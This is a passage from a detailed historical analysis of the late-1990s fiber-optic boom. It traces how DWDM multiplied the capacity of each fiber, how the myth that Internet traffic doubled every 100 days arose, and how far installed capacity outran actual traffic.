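Manufacturers first added channels by packing them more closely. Earlier systems spaced their wavelengths 3 to 4 nm apart, according to Paul Shumate of the research company Bellcore, quoted by Kotelly. Eight channels at that spacing take up 21 to 28 nm, most of the band that erbium amplifiers could then strengthen. Ciena's 16 channels ran from 1,545.32 to 1,557.36 nm, so they were 0.8 nm apart and took up only 12 nm. Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* gives the spacing as 1.6 nm, but 16 channels would then take up 24 nm, not 12.

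The narrower spacing left room for more than twice as many channels. At a trade show in June 1996, manufacturers were already describing much larger systems. Ciena's had 40 channels at 2.5 gigabits per second each, Pirelli's had 32 channels, and Alcatel's had 16 channels at 10 gigabits per second each, for a total of 160 gigabits per second.

These larger systems took years to become common. In March 1998, Lucent's Kathy Szelag said nearly all commercial systems were limited to 80 gigabits per second, from either 32 channels at 2.5 gigabits or eight at 10 (Hardy 1998, *Lucent unveils terabit dwdm system*). Szelag was promoting a larger system, so she had a reason to understate what competitors' systems could carry. But *Pump Up the Bandwidth* (Meade 1998) gives a similar picture for that August: 16 channels were common, a growing number of vendors had 32, and 40 were "not far away".

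Channels of 10 gigabits were even rarer. According to Ryan, MCI had started using them with Pirelli's DWDM equipment in early 1997. Fiber Optics Online's *IXC Goes Long with OC-192 DWDM; Transponder Solutions on the Way* (1998) reports that in September 1998 IXC Communications claimed the longest deployment of eight such channels.

The larger system Szelag was promoting, Lucent's WaveStar OLS 400G, halved the channel spacing again, to 50 gigahertz, or about 0.4 nm. Lucent advertised 3.2 terabits (trillion bits) per second, the total for eight fibers carrying 400 gigabits each. It also advertised 80 channels. Photonics Media gives the options as up to 80 channels at 2.5 gigabits, up to 40 at 10 gigabits, or a mixture. The system could carry fewer 10-gigabit channels because each needs more of the amplifier's power. With all 80 channels in use at 2.5 gigabits, a fiber carried only 200 gigabits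 per second.

AT&T immediately pledged to use the system to raise its network's capacity tenfold, according to Business Standard (1998). Lucent planned to start shipping it in the fourth quarter of 1998. AT&T would test it that quarter and might have it in its network as early as the first half of 1999. However, the first North American company to announce live traffic on the system was Winstar, in about March 2000, on a ring between New York and Washington, as Light Reading's *Winstar Goes Live on Lucent WaveStar* reports. This was two years after Lucent announced the system, though AT&T may have used it earlier without announcing it.

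To reach 80 channels at 10 gigabits, Lucent added a second band of wavelengths, just above the usual one, with its own amplifiers. Like the first band, it could hold up to 40 channels at 10 gigabits. In January 2001, Photonics Media (2001) reported that the Japanese carrier NTT Communications had become Lucent's first customer for a two-band system. Lucent described the growth from 2.5 to 400 gigabits as a 16,000 percent increase, repeating Sprint's error. Capacity 160 times as large is an increase of 15,900 percent.

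Lucent's next product, the OLS 800G, offered 80 channels at 10 gigabits per second or 320 at 2.5. It was expected to go on sale in the first quarter of 2001, and the carrier Global Crossing was to test it first, according to Photonics Media's *Lucent Upgrades WaveStar to 320-Channel, 800-Gb/s Transmission*.

In April 2000, Photonics Media described a trial in which MCI WorldCom sent 1 terabit per second over one fiber between Dallas and Longview, Texas. The trial used a Nortel system designed for up to 160 channels at 10 gigabits per second each, or 1.6 terabits per second in total. In January 2001, WorldCom lit its New York to Washington route with Nortel equipment and put the capacity at 1.6 terabits per second on a single fiber, according to Photonics Media's *WorldCom Lights High-Capacity Network*.

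Nortel's figure probably counts both directions. *Find Success With Refurbished Nortel OPTera LHs*, a page from the reseller Worldwide Supply, lists up to 80 channels at 10 gigabits per second on a fiber pair and up to 800 gigabits per second on a single fiber. A reseller's page is weak evidence, but 80 channels each way through the same fiber would explain all of these numbers. If all 160 channels ran in one direction, the best commercial capacity in early 2001 was 1,600 gigabits per second, twice the total in the table.

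Nortel's system also came later than planned. Nortel announced it in May 1999 and expected to ship it by the end of that year, with significant commercial deployment during 2000, according to Lightwave's *Nortel goes for broke with 6.4 Tbits*. By April 2000, the expected date had moved to the second quarter. Sprint waited until such equipment was proven. Lightwave's *Legacy fiber meets long-haul network needs* describes Sprint deploying "mature" 80-channel systems at 10 gigabits and saving substantially as a result.

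### Laboratory records

Experimental systems had far more capacity than commercial products, but at first only over short distances. At a conference in early 1996, several groups reported sending 1 terabit per second through one fiber. The best result, from Fujitsu, covered 150 km, a limit Hecht attributes to dispersion and the amplifiers' uneven gain. Ciena's product of that year carried 40 gigabits per second over 600 km.

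Multiplying capacity by distance gives a fairer measure of progress, because noise and dispersion build up along the route.

| Year | Laboratory | Capacity (terabits per second) | Distance (km) | Capacity × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Fujitsu | 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 1998 | Bell Laboratories | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 1998 | NTT | 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 2001 | Alcatel | 3 | 7,380 | about 22,000 |

Bell Laboratories used 100 channels at 10 gigabits per second and, according to Lucent (1998), an experimental amplifier with an unusually wide band. NTT used 50 channels at 20 gigabits per second. Alcatel's main advance was sending signals far enough to cross the Atlantic. Scifres, who headed the optics supplier SDL, wrote in December 1999 that researchers had demonstrated rates of up to 3 terabits per second.

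In five years, the product of capacity and distance rose nearly 150-fold, while the capacity in these experiments only tripled. Commercial systems were catching up with what researchers could already do. In 2001, carriers began to install systems with 80 channels at 10 gigabits per second, fewer channels than Bell Laboratories had sent over 400 km three years earlier. Manufacturers could turn existing laboratory results into reliable equipment, so for a few years their products could improve faster than the research did.

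### Three growth rates

Going from 2.5 to 800 gigabits per second is a 320-fold increase, or about 8.3 doublings. Over five years, that is one doubling every seven months. Scifres wrote in December 1999 that carriers were installing systems with up to 200 times the capacity of five years before, which is a similar rate of one doubling every eight months.

Other estimates of the growth rate are much lower. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, estimated that capacity roughly doubled each year and compared the trend to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Alferness estimates that capacity grew a hundredfold every ten years on average over three decades, which means it doubled every 18 months. In five years, 2.5 gigabits would grow to 80 at Coffman and Odlyzko's rate and 25 at Alferness's.

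Much of the gap between the seven-month and one-year doubling times comes from the choice of starting point. The seven-month figure starts from a single channel in 1995, so it includes the first jump to several channels. The four-channel system AT&T bought late that year accounts for two of the 8.3 doublings. From that system's 10 gigabits per second to the 800 reached in January 2001, capacity doubled every ten months.

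The growth rate also depends on whether one counts equipment on sale or equipment in service. Ciena's 40-gigabit system carried live traffic from October 1996, and Winstar's 400-gigabit system was live by about March 2000. That is a tenfold rise in 41 months, or a doubling every 12 months, which matches Coffman and Odlyzko's rate. Their rate is approximate. When they wrote that traffic doubled each year, they meant growth of anywhere from 70% to 150%. If they were as loose about capacity, a doubling time of ten months would also fit, but seven months would not.

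Alferness's rate is slower because it covers a much longer period. His chart shows laboratory records, but commercial systems follow nearly the same trend when measured from AT&T's first system in 1980.

| Period | Best commercial capacity of one fiber | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 1987 | 45 megabits to 1.7 gigabits per second | 37-fold | 16 months |
| 1987 to 1995 | 1.7 to 2.5 gigabits per second | 1.5-fold | about 14 years |
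| 1995 to 2001 | 2.5 to 800 gigabits per second | 320-fold | 7 months |
| 1980 to 2001 | 45 megabits to 800 gigabits per second | 18,000-fold | 18 months |

The figures for the 1980s are AT&T's, and another manufacturer's might shift the dates by a year or so. Even so, capacity hardly grew between 1987 and 1995, because the next higher bit rate arrived late and adding wavelengths was not economical without optical amplifiers. Growth after 1995 was so fast partly because it made up for those eight years.

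*Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* (Essiambre and Tkach, 2012) implies slower growth, about a thousandfold in the first two decades of commercial fiber, or a doubling every two years. That figure is for single-mode fiber, whose core is so narrow that light can take only one path. A thousandfold rise to 800 gigabits would start from 0.8 gigabits, well above AT&T's 45 megabits in 1980, so a higher starting point probably explains most of the difference.

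Most of the growth in fiber capacity after 1995 came from adding channels. The number of channels rose from one to 80, which is 6.3 doublings, while the bit rate of each channel rose from 2.5 to 10 gigabits per second, which is two. The fourfold rise in bit rate was also fast by historical standards. Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling Optical Fiber Networks* (2015) puts the long-run growth of commercial bit rates per wavelength at about 20% a year. At that rate, a 2.5-gigabit channel would have reached only about 6 gigabits per second after five years.

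## Why did carriers lay more fiber when they could add wavelengths?

By 1998, carriers could multiply the capacity of old cable without digging, yet they laid long-distance fiber faster than ever. The market research firm KMI estimated that they installed 2.7 million fiber-kilometers in the United States that year, after average growth of 58% a year since 1993 (Richards, 1999, *are you heading for BANDWIDTH BLOAT?*). That is about 1.7 million fiber miles, counting each strand separately. The long-distance carriers in the FCC's survey had owned only 2.6 million fiber miles at the end of 1995.

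Lightwave's *Year 2000 fiber deployment in North America expected to reach 11 million* (2000) reports that in March 2000, KMI expected long-distance carriers in North America to lay 11 million fiber-kilometers during the year, more than four times as much as in 1997. This figure must cover only long-distance networks, because Lightwave's *Keep those cable spools rolling* (1999) gives KMI's total for all fiber in North America in 1999 as 17.1 million fiber-kilometers.

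The new cables also held many more fiber strands than earlier ones. In 1995, the average long-distance route had about 27 strands. Qwest and Williams, two of the new national carriers, averaged 96 per cable, and other carriers planned 144. Metromedia Fiber Network put 432 in its cable between New York and Washington.

The change was already visible in the FCC's figures for 1996. IXC Communications owned about 16 strands per route mile in 1995, and the next year it added 73 strands for every new route mile. MCI, an established carrier, added 28 that year. KMI put the average for new cables in North America at 38 strands in 1997 and 90 in 2000.

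Dividing KMI's fiber totals by these averages gives about 70,000 km of new cable in 1997 and 120,000 km in 2000. The amount of fiber laid each year grew fourfold between those years, while the length of cable grew only 1.7-fold. Most of the growth came from putting more strands in each cable, which cost much less than digging another trench.

### The cost of extra strands

Extra strands of fiber were cheap once a trench was open, as they had been in the 1980s. According to Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery*, written after the crash, it also made sense to leave empty ducts in the trench.

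The 1986 prices in Blustain and colleagues' study work out to about $635 per strand per mile, including splicing, which is a rough upper limit on what the extra strands cost. Adding 70 strands at that price to an average mid-1990s route would raise its cost from Kraushaar's $65,000 per mile to about $109,000, so a carrier would get about 3.6 times as many strands for 1.7 times the money. The real cost was probably lower. At KMI's 1998 conference, people were discussing a forecast that falling fiber prices could bankrupt the smaller manufacturers.

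DWDM weakened the case for buying so many strands. Three fiber pairs with 16 channels each can carry as much as 48 pairs with one channel each, so a carrier with a 96-strand cable and Ciena's 1996 equipment might not need its fourth pair for years. Spare strands were still a cheap way to avoid digging again, but carriers had become less likely to need them.

Carriers could also sell the strands they did not need. From January 1998 to June 1999, American long-distance carriers provided more than 64,000 route miles of dark fiber to others under long-term contracts called indefeasible rights of use. According to KMI, this trade encouraged new construction and helped pay for it. Metromedia's business was leasing fiber to carriers and companies, which explains its 432 strands better than a forecast of its own traffic would. But buyers of dark fiber could also install DWDM, and would then need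 fewer strands.

### Why carriers opened new trenches

Many of the carriers laying fiber had no existing cable to add wavelengths to. After regulatory changes opened the long-distance market further, 13 new carriers lit fiber networks in North America between 1997 and 1999. KMI estimated that AT&T, MCI, Sprint and WorldCom owned nearly three-quarters of long-distance fiber in 1996 but only 30% in 1999.

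These shares imply that companies other than the four big carriers laid at least 70% of the new fiber, however much the four added. If the four had added none, the total would have grown 2.5-fold and the others would have laid all the new fiber. If the four had doubled their fiber, the others would have laid about 81% of the new fiber.

New carriers therefore account for much of the boom, but they could have leased strands instead of laying their own cable, as the trade in dark fiber shows many companies did. A new carrier's lack of a network is a better explanation for the first new cable on a route than for the fifth, because by then each earlier builder had spare strands to lease out.

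Established carriers were also laying new fiber. In late 1999, KMI expected carriers such as AT&T, MCI WorldCom and Sprint to install 30% of that year's new fiber, compared with 29% for the emerging national carriers. It also predicted that the established carriers would start laying new cable aggressively along their older routes in 2000.

Carriers may have laid new fiber partly because old fiber suited DWDM less well. KMI expected 80% of the long-distance fiber laid in North America in 1999 to be non-zero-dispersion-shifted fiber or another type designed for DWDM. This forecast is weak evidence that the old fiber was inadequate, because a carrier laying a cable for any reason would choose the newest type.

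Electronic Design's *Optical Networks Will Come To The Rescue As Bandwidth Demands Increase* (2000) said that even the oldest fiber could carry about 10 gigabits per second. On long routes, signals at that rate needed compensating fiber, but Sprint later ran 80 channels of 10 gigabits per second each on its old cable. MIT Technology Review reported in 1999 that AT&T and MCI had avoided laying expensive new cables by adding wavelengths. Old fiber, especially dispersion-shifted fiber, made DWDM more expensive but seldom ruled it out.

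Another explanation is that each carrier planned for a large share of the market. If ten companies each build for a fifth of the expected traffic, together they build twice the capacity needed to carry it. The evidence for this is indirect. Laser Focus World counted some 40 companies with Internet backbones, the long-distance links that connect local networks, and many ran parallel links on the main routes. In *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame*, Fordahl (2002) reported that analysts thought the upstart carriers had sought growth at all costs, but several of those carriers had already failed, so the analysts were judging in hindsight.

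The case for parallel networks was plausible at the time. KMI's Richard Mack told Richards that several could be profitable, since AT&T's sales had never shrunk even as it lost a large part of the long-distance market. A company can lose market share without losing sales as long as the market grows faster than its share falls, so a carrier had to know how fast traffic was growing.

A carrier could read about its rivals' new routes in the trade press but could not see how full they were. AT&T had published its traffic and capacity while it was a monopoly, to persuade regulators to approve its plans, but Hecht explains that competing carriers kept such figures secret. The FCC asked long-distance carriers about their Internet traffic for its 1996 survey, but Kraushaar found that too few gave adequate answers for the results to be published.

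Investors made it easier to build without this information. Hecht says money was readily available at low interest, and a speaker at an industry forum in March 2001 estimated the dubious loans for new fiber at about $250 billion. In *WSJ fiber stories off the mark*, Brown quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying in late 2000 that for the builders "getting the money was the easy part". Brown thought the newspaper's reasoning was superficial, but Hecht's account supports the newspaper on this point.

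Capital was cheap, so carriers could afford both to lay cable and to add wavelengths. Of the 39 American long-distance carriers in KMI's March 2000 report, 22 had already installed DWDM. Investors put their money into fiber rather than elsewhere because they expected enormous growth in traffic, and for several years one statistic seemed to confirm that expectation.

### "Doubling every 100 days"

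The claim that Internet traffic doubled every three or four months was roughly true in 1995 and 1996. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that traffic on American backbones rose from 16 terabytes (trillion bytes) a month in December 1994 to 1,500 in December 1996, doubling every 3.7 months. Dreazen, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, attributes the surge to web browsers and flat-rate pricing, which turned a tool for academics into a consumer service.

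Traffic then slowed to about one doubling a year, but people kept citing the old rate. According to Laser Focus World, a telecommunications trade association later traced that figure to a February 1997 press release from WorldCom. Dreazen writes that the first formal mention was in a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted Mike O'Dell, chief scientist at UUNET, one of the largest backbone companies and owned by WorldCom.

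In April 1998 the claim appeared in a US Commerce Department report, *The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry and colleagues). The report gives it as an estimate by UUNET on page 8, but on page 2 it states as fact, with an endnote, that "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days." The Associated Press attributed the page 2 version to "the government" and did not mention UUNET. A month later, *Internet Info for Real People* (Curt 1998) singled out the claim as the line people remembered from the report. According to Laser Focus World, the underlying figures went no further than 1996.

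The FCC repeated the number too. By 2000, executives and officials were using it to describe the present:

- In September, Kevin Boyne, UUNET's chief operating officer, told the Washington Post that Internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.
- In October, Business Week printed the three-month figure, as Odlyzko, in *Internet growth myths*, records.
- Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the FCC, wrote in a book published that year that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. Two years later he told Dreazen there had been "just no way" that traffic could justify all the networks.
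- James Crowe, the head of the new carrier Level 3, cited the claim to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fiber could not meet demand within the next few years, according to Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*.

Anyone could have used simple arithmetic to check the claim that traffic was doubling every three months. The US government funded the main backbone until the end of 1994, when its traffic was well measured at about 15 terabytes a month. Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold in a year, so Coffman and Odlyzko multiplied the 1994 figure by 16 for each of the six years to the end of 2000. The table also shows results for slower versions of the claim.

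| Claimed doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in six years | Implied traffic at the end of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16-fold | 17 million-fold | 250 million terabytes a month |
| 100 days | 13-fold | 4 million-fold | 60 million terabytes a month |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 262,000-fold | 3.9 million terabytes a month |

Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that traffic at the end of 2000 was 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month, so even the slowest version of the claim is more than 100 times too high. A total of 250 million terabytes a month, divided among 150 million American users, would be 5 megabits per second for each person, day and night. Most people still connected through modems that ran at 28 kilobits per second at best, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day.

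According to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*, investors' second mistake was to apply the Internet's supposed growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997, the Internet used only about 10% of the bandwidth in American long-distance networks. Private lines and other business data used 45% and were growing by 40% a year, while voice used 45% and was growing by 10% a year. Even with the Internet doubling every year, total bandwidth use was growing by only about a third annually.

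Some investors also believed that traffic would fill any capacity a carrier installed. In April 1998, the Wall Street analyst Jack Grubman compared bandwidth to an attic, which always gets filled. Coffman and Odlyzko tested this idea on the British academic network JANET, which doubled its link to the United States from 45 to 90 megabits per second in May 1998. JANET reported brisk use of the new capacity in a press release, with afternoon traffic above 80 megabits per second. But in the daily records, traffic rose by less than a third in the following days, and weekday use of the link fell from nearly 60% of capacity to about 35%.

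The 100-day claim did not start the construction boom. Qwest already had 2,569 route miles at the end of 1996, and Frontier, another new national builder, planned its first 13,000 miles in 1997. Channel Futures' *Fiber Buildout Boom Continues* attributes the building to a bandwidth shortage in 1996 and 1997, which followed a real surge in traffic. The claim mattered more later, when carriers and their bankers needed a reason to keep building. Kevin Werbach, a former FCC official, told Dreazen that the claim's source was not to blame for what happened to the carriers.

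Better estimates of Internet traffic growth were available. Coffman and Odlyzko wrote in early 1998 that growth had slowed to about a doubling each year. The consulting firms Probe Research and Ovum published similar figures, and MIT Technology Review reported in March 1999 that Internet traffic "roughly doubles each year". Hecht recalls that few people in the industry paid much attention to Odlyzko's figures.

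### Capacity counted as traffic

WorldCom officials later conceded that Internet traffic had rarely, if ever, doubled every 100 days. They told Dreazen that the number described the capacity of UUNET's network, which was growing very fast to meet orders from Internet service providers. People familiar with the company said that UUNET routinely counted capacity as traffic. Vint Cerf, one of the Internet's designers and by then a WorldCom executive, called the number an honest description of the demand the company saw.

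UUNET's statements support the distinction between traffic growth and capacity growth. O'Dell (2000) warned of "the dangers of linear thinking in an exponential world" in his slides for *The future of the Internet*, a talk at Stanford that May. In a message that Mauch (2010) quotes, Odlyzko notes that O'Dell's figure of doubling every four months referred to UUNET's capacity, measured in OC-12 miles (an OC-12 link carries 622 megabits per second). In an email at the end of 2000, O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling annually while capacity grew eightfold. A few months earlier, Boyne had told the Washington Post that usage doubled every three months.

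A network's capacity can grow faster than its traffic for a while. Capacity measured in OC-12 miles is proportional to the length of each link, so it rises when a company extends its network to new cities, even if customers send no more data. Links also come in fixed sizes, each with four times the capacity of the one before, so a carrier that outgrows one has to buy far more than it needs. Customers also prefer lightly used links because they respond faster. On the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States, capacity grew by 165% a year from 1996 to early 2001, while traffic grew by 88% a year.

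But the gap O'Dell described could not last long. If capacity grows eightfold every year and traffic only doubles, the share of the network in use falls by three-quarters each year. A network that was 40% full would be 10% full after one year and 2.5% full after two.

Listeners also mistook a statement about one company for one about the whole Internet. Jessica Yu, who had worked at UUNET, wrote to a network operators' mailing list that she had heard O'Dell say network traffic was doubling every 100 days, and had understood him to mean UUNET's traffic. Odlyzko (2010) agreed that O'Dell and UUNET's chief executive, John Sidgmore, had spoken only about their own network, but believed they had meant its capacity rather than its traffic. But in *Uunet's John Sidgmore preaches his technological gospel to Yvonne Chan*, Chan describes Sidgmore talking about the Internet itself, and quotes him as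 saying that anyone not scared by growth of 1,000% a year did not understand it.

Odlyzko's *Internet growth* shows that the capacity of the whole Internet did not double every three months either, as some defenders of the figure claimed. In 1994, the backbone had slightly more capacity than two 45-megabit links across the country. Doubling every three months for six years would have turned it into more than 600,000 coast-to-coast links of 2.5 gigabits. Even with the 800-gigabit systems of 2001, those links would have filled about 40 cables of 96 strands each.

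### Did DWDM surprise the planners?

DWDM was not a secret, since Sprint and Ciena had advertised it in 1996 as a way to avoid laying fiber. But a planner who expected traffic to grow fast enough would conclude that the network needed more wavelengths and more cable. The calculation is:

growth in lit strands needed = growth in traffic ÷ growth in capacity per strand

David Clark of MIT told MIT Technology Review in 1999 that the capacity of a fiber was doubling every 12 months. If traffic also doubled each year, a carrier could keep up by replacing equipment, without adding strands. If traffic doubled every 100 days, or 13-fold a year, the carrier would need more than six times as many strands each year as the year before, even if it always had the best DWDM equipment.

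How soon carriers would need more fiber depended on how fast they expected traffic to grow. With Lucent's 400-gigabit system, announced in February 1998, a 96-strand cable could carry 19.2 terabits per second in each direction. Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate for all American Internet backbone traffic at the end of that year works out to an average of 15 to 24 gigabits per second, about a thousandth of the cable's capacity. Traffic would have to double about ten times to fill the cable, which would take under three years if it doubled every 100 days and ten years if it doubled every year. Peaks in traffic would fill the cable somewhat sooner, but dividing traffic among many routes would delay this.

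People who understood DWDM still disagreed about whether capacity would run short. *The Fiber-Optic Challenge of Information Infrastructures*, a paper from the mid-1990s, estimated that carriers were using less than one ten-thousandth of the capacity of installed fiber, and predicted that DWDM would make the rest usable. But it also extrapolated Web traffic growth of eightfold a year, or a billionfold in a decade, and so expected backbones to fall behind. Clark, looking at the same technology, predicted, "We're going to drown in fiber."

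The carriers Richards interviewed for her February 1999 article saw a shortage. Ron Harden of Williams said that customers in some places could not get even a 45-megabit line from his major competitors. Anthony Palma of Frontier did not expect to have capacity he could not fill, and Mike Guess of IXC thought the biggest challenge for every carrier would be keeping up with demand. All three worked for companies that sold capacity, but the shortage was probably real in places, since many new routes were not yet in service.

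Harden still had doubts. He wondered whether there would be a glut in twelve months, once networks like his own were lit, though he recalled that a glut predicted two years earlier had not come. He also said it made no economic sense that prices were "spiraling downward" despite the shortage. Falling equipment costs could explain part of the decline, but so could sellers competing for customers before their new networks opened.

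The analysts expected construction to slow, and some said DWDM was a reason. Stephen Montgomery of the research firm ElectroniCast listed the ways to enlarge a backbone in order: raise the bit rate to 10 gigabits, add wavelengths, then add more wavelengths or go to 40 gigabits, with digging more trenches as "the last option". Mack observed that DWDM had made it unclear what counted as a "filled" network. Dana Cooperson of the research firm RHK had told MIT Technology Review that adding wavelengths was cheaper than adding fiber, and she expected construction to end in 2001 or 2002. Yet she did not foresee a glut, and thought people would find a use for any brief excess.

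Later forecasts correctly predicted when installation would start to fall but greatly underestimated how far. In the fall of 1999, KMI predicted that worldwide installation of long-distance fiber would peak at 30.1 million fiber-kilometers in 2000 and fall to 21.3 million by 2004. The following March, it predicted that installation in North America would fall from 11 million to 8 million over the same years, as carriers reached sufficient capacity and turned to networks within cities. As late as November 2000, Electronic Design reported that nearly everyone in the industry wanted to expand the optical backbone a thousandfold, and called a glut unlikely even after such an expansion.

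## How far did capacity outrun traffic, and how much of the gap came from DWDM?

At the end of 2000, traffic on all the Internet backbones in the United States averaged between 60 and 105 gigabits per second. A month later, carriers were installing equipment that could send 800 gigabits per second through one fiber. The excess of capacity already equipped for use was fairly modest, but the excess would have been enormous if all the installed fiber had been fitted with the best equipment on sale.

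### How much traffic there was

Coffman and Odlyzko estimated backbone traffic for December of each year up to 2000. Odlyzko added estimates for 2001 and 2002 in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*.

| December | Terabytes a month | Average in gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | 0.003 |
| 1991 | 2.0 | 0.006 |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 0.013 |
| 1993 | 8.3 | 0.025 |
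| 1994 | 16.3 | 0.05 |
| 1995 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 4.5 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 7–12 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 15–24 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 30–48 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 60–105 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 120–210 |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | 240–420 |

The figures up to 1994 are measurements. The later ones are estimates, because the private companies that took over the backbone published much less. Coffman and Odlyzko (1999), in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, worked out the traffic at the end of 1997 in two ways:

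- Public exchange points, where backbone companies passed traffic to one another, carried about 1,200 terabytes a month. Coffman and Odlyzko assumed that half of all traffic stayed on one company's network and that 40% of the rest went through private connections. The exchange points would then have handled 30% of the total, which makes the total 4,000 terabytes.
- MCI reported carrying 170 terabytes a week, or about 740 a month. If it had 20% to 30% of the market, as people in the industry believed, all the backbones together carried 2,500 to 3,700 terabytes.

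They also made a rough check based on the number of users. Twenty million home accounts, each online for 25 hours a month at about 5 kilobits per second, would produce about 1,000 terabytes a month. Offices had more computers than homes did, so the total should have been at least 2,000 terabytes. The market shares were guesses, but even a twofold error would be small compared with the capacity of an 800-gigabit-per-second fiber.

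For later years, Coffman and Odlyzko relied on growth rates from networks that kept records. Internet traffic at the Australian carrier Telstra, for example, almost exactly doubled each year from November 1997 to November 2000. This steady growth is evidence against some analysts' view that a sudden slowdown in traffic growth in 2000 left sensibly planned networks half empty.

According to the 1999 study, commercial backbones at the end of 1997 had the equivalent of 2,100 links of 45 megabits per second, or 190 gigabits per second with both directions added together. A packet crossed about 2.5 links, so the backbones could deliver about 75 gigabits per second. Average traffic used 10% to 16% of that. Yet customers who ordered a 45-megabit line at the time had to wait close to a year, so low average use alone is poor evidence of a glut.

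### One fiber and the whole Internet

Odlyzko (2002), in *Traffic Growth and Network Spending*, put American backbone traffic in October 2002 at about 100,000 terabytes a month, or 300 gigabits per second. He compared this with the 800 gigabits per second that a single fiber with 80 channels could carry. Other estimates varied, but none exceeded the capacity of one such fiber. In July, Odlyzko (2002) had cited a range of 180 to 300 gigabits per second in reply to a network engineer who would have been surprised by a figure above about 150. Shing Yin of the research firm RHK, quoted in Laser Focus World, estimated 500 gigabits per second for all of North America at the end of the year.

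Counting telephone calls and private lines does not narrow the gap between capacity and traffic much. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that at the end of 2000, long-distance voice traffic was 53,000 terabytes a month, private line traffic was 6,000 to 11,000, and traffic on other public data networks was 3,000. Including the Internet, all American long-distance traffic averaged 245 to 305 gigabits per second.

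Of course, no carrier could have put the country's traffic on one fiber, because a fiber connects only two places. A rough calculation shows how much equipped capacity the Internet traffic of 2002 needed. If each packet crossed 2.5 links, 300 gigabits of traffic put a load of 750 gigabits on the links. Traffic also comes in peaks, which Laser Focus World put at three to four times the normal level. Allowing for a factor of four, and then doubling the total to provide a backup for every link, gives:

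300 × 2.5 × 4 × 2 = 6,000 gigabits per second

That is the capacity of seven or eight fibers, each running between one pair of cities. The size of the traffic peaks is the least certain part of this estimate. Lightwave's *TIA calls for more U.S. optical capacity* (2002) reports that the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), a trade group, put the ratio of peak to average Internet traffic at 3 to 10, depending on how many users share the link. A ratio of 10 would require 19 fibers, while many of the new cables had 96 on every route.

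In mid-2002, Internet links between New York and Washington, the busiest route, had a capacity of about 140 gigabits per second, according to TeleGeography, a research firm that Odlyzko cites. Metromedia's cable on that route had 216 fiber pairs. With 800 gigabits per second on each strand, they could have carried 173 terabits per second each way, more than 1,200 times as much.

The traffic was also split among some 40 companies with their own backbones. Laser Focus World observed that even the largest links between cities used only a few 10-gigabit channels, and that many ran at 2.5 gigabits or 622 megabits per second. Each company needed its own links, backups and room for growth, so the 40 networks had more idle equipment than one large network would have had with the same traffic.

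Estimates of how much equipped capacity was in use were far less dramatic than the one-fiber comparison. In March 2001, the investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that traffic used an average of 3% of American capacity. Newspapers and investors took this to mean that 97% of the network was surplus. But Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001) reports that, according to the bank's analysts, average use had been only about 15% between 1985 and 1990. The analysts had also left out the capacity that carriers reserve for failures, which one analyst put at 40% of a typical network.

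*Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) gives the bank's revised figures of 6.6% for 2000 and 10.7% for 2002, which do allow for the reserve. Compared with the historical 15%, these figures mean that the equipped network had a little over twice the usual capacity for its traffic in 2000 and 1.4 times the usual capacity in 2002. If 3% is the right figure for the boom, the network had five times the usual capacity.

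The fiber manufacturer OFS Fitel drew the opposite conclusion from the same 10.7%. It multiplied that average by a peak-to-average ratio of 10 to estimate peak use at 107%, and warned of a shortage by the following winter. However, a ratio of 10 suits a link with few users better than a national average. Merrill Lynch thought 5 or 6 was closer, which would put peak use at 54% to 64%. OFS Fitel also had a commercial interest in the warning because it sold fiber. The TIA at first supported the warning, and its president predicted that some callers would not get a dial tone. By that fall, the TIA's own study had concluded that most long routes between the largest cities had enough capacity for another year or two.

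### What happened when links grew

If high prices or crowded links had been holding back a lot of traffic, new capacity would have filled quickly. Records from a few academic networks show the extent to which it did.

When the British network JANET doubled its transatlantic link in May 1998, its traffic grew much less than its capacity. Daily records that Coffman and Odlyzko reproduce show that the link brought in about 270 gigabytes a day from the United States on weekdays before the change, leaving out a public holiday, and about 316 afterward, an increase of 17%. Weekend traffic rose by only about 5%. Afternoon use passed 80 megabits per second after the upgrade, but 316 gigabytes a day averages only about 30 megabits per second. The old link had probably been full at its busiest hours and partly empty otherwise, so doubling it added only the traffic that it couldn't carry at those hours.

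The Swiss network SWITCH had a more severe bottleneck, with its link to the United States losing more than 20% of packets at peak times at the end of 1998. After an upgrade, traffic jumped by 42% between November and January, then went back to roughly doubling each year. Traffic at the University of Waterloo in Canada also doubled about once a year for most of the 1990s, whether or not the university had just enlarged its link.

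Abilene, the network of an American university consortium, had almost no bottleneck. Its backbone had 13 links of about 2.5 gigabits per second, and most members connected to it at 155 megabits per second. Average use of the backbone rose from about 1.5% of capacity in June 2000 to 4.1% in April 2001. Coffman and Odlyzko conclude that traffic "did not explode", but if the backbone stayed the same size, traffic was growing fast enough to more than triple each year. Even at that rate, the average load would have needed over two and a half more years to reach the links' full capacity.

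Universities were good places to look for hidden demand because they had fast connections and users who tried new programs early. The evidence from commercial networks is thinner. AboveNet, the only large American Internet provider that published detailed statistics, used 29% of the capacity of its long-distance links in February 2000. It then added a lot of capacity, and the share in use fell to 12% by June and 10% by April 2001.

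### What raised potential capacity

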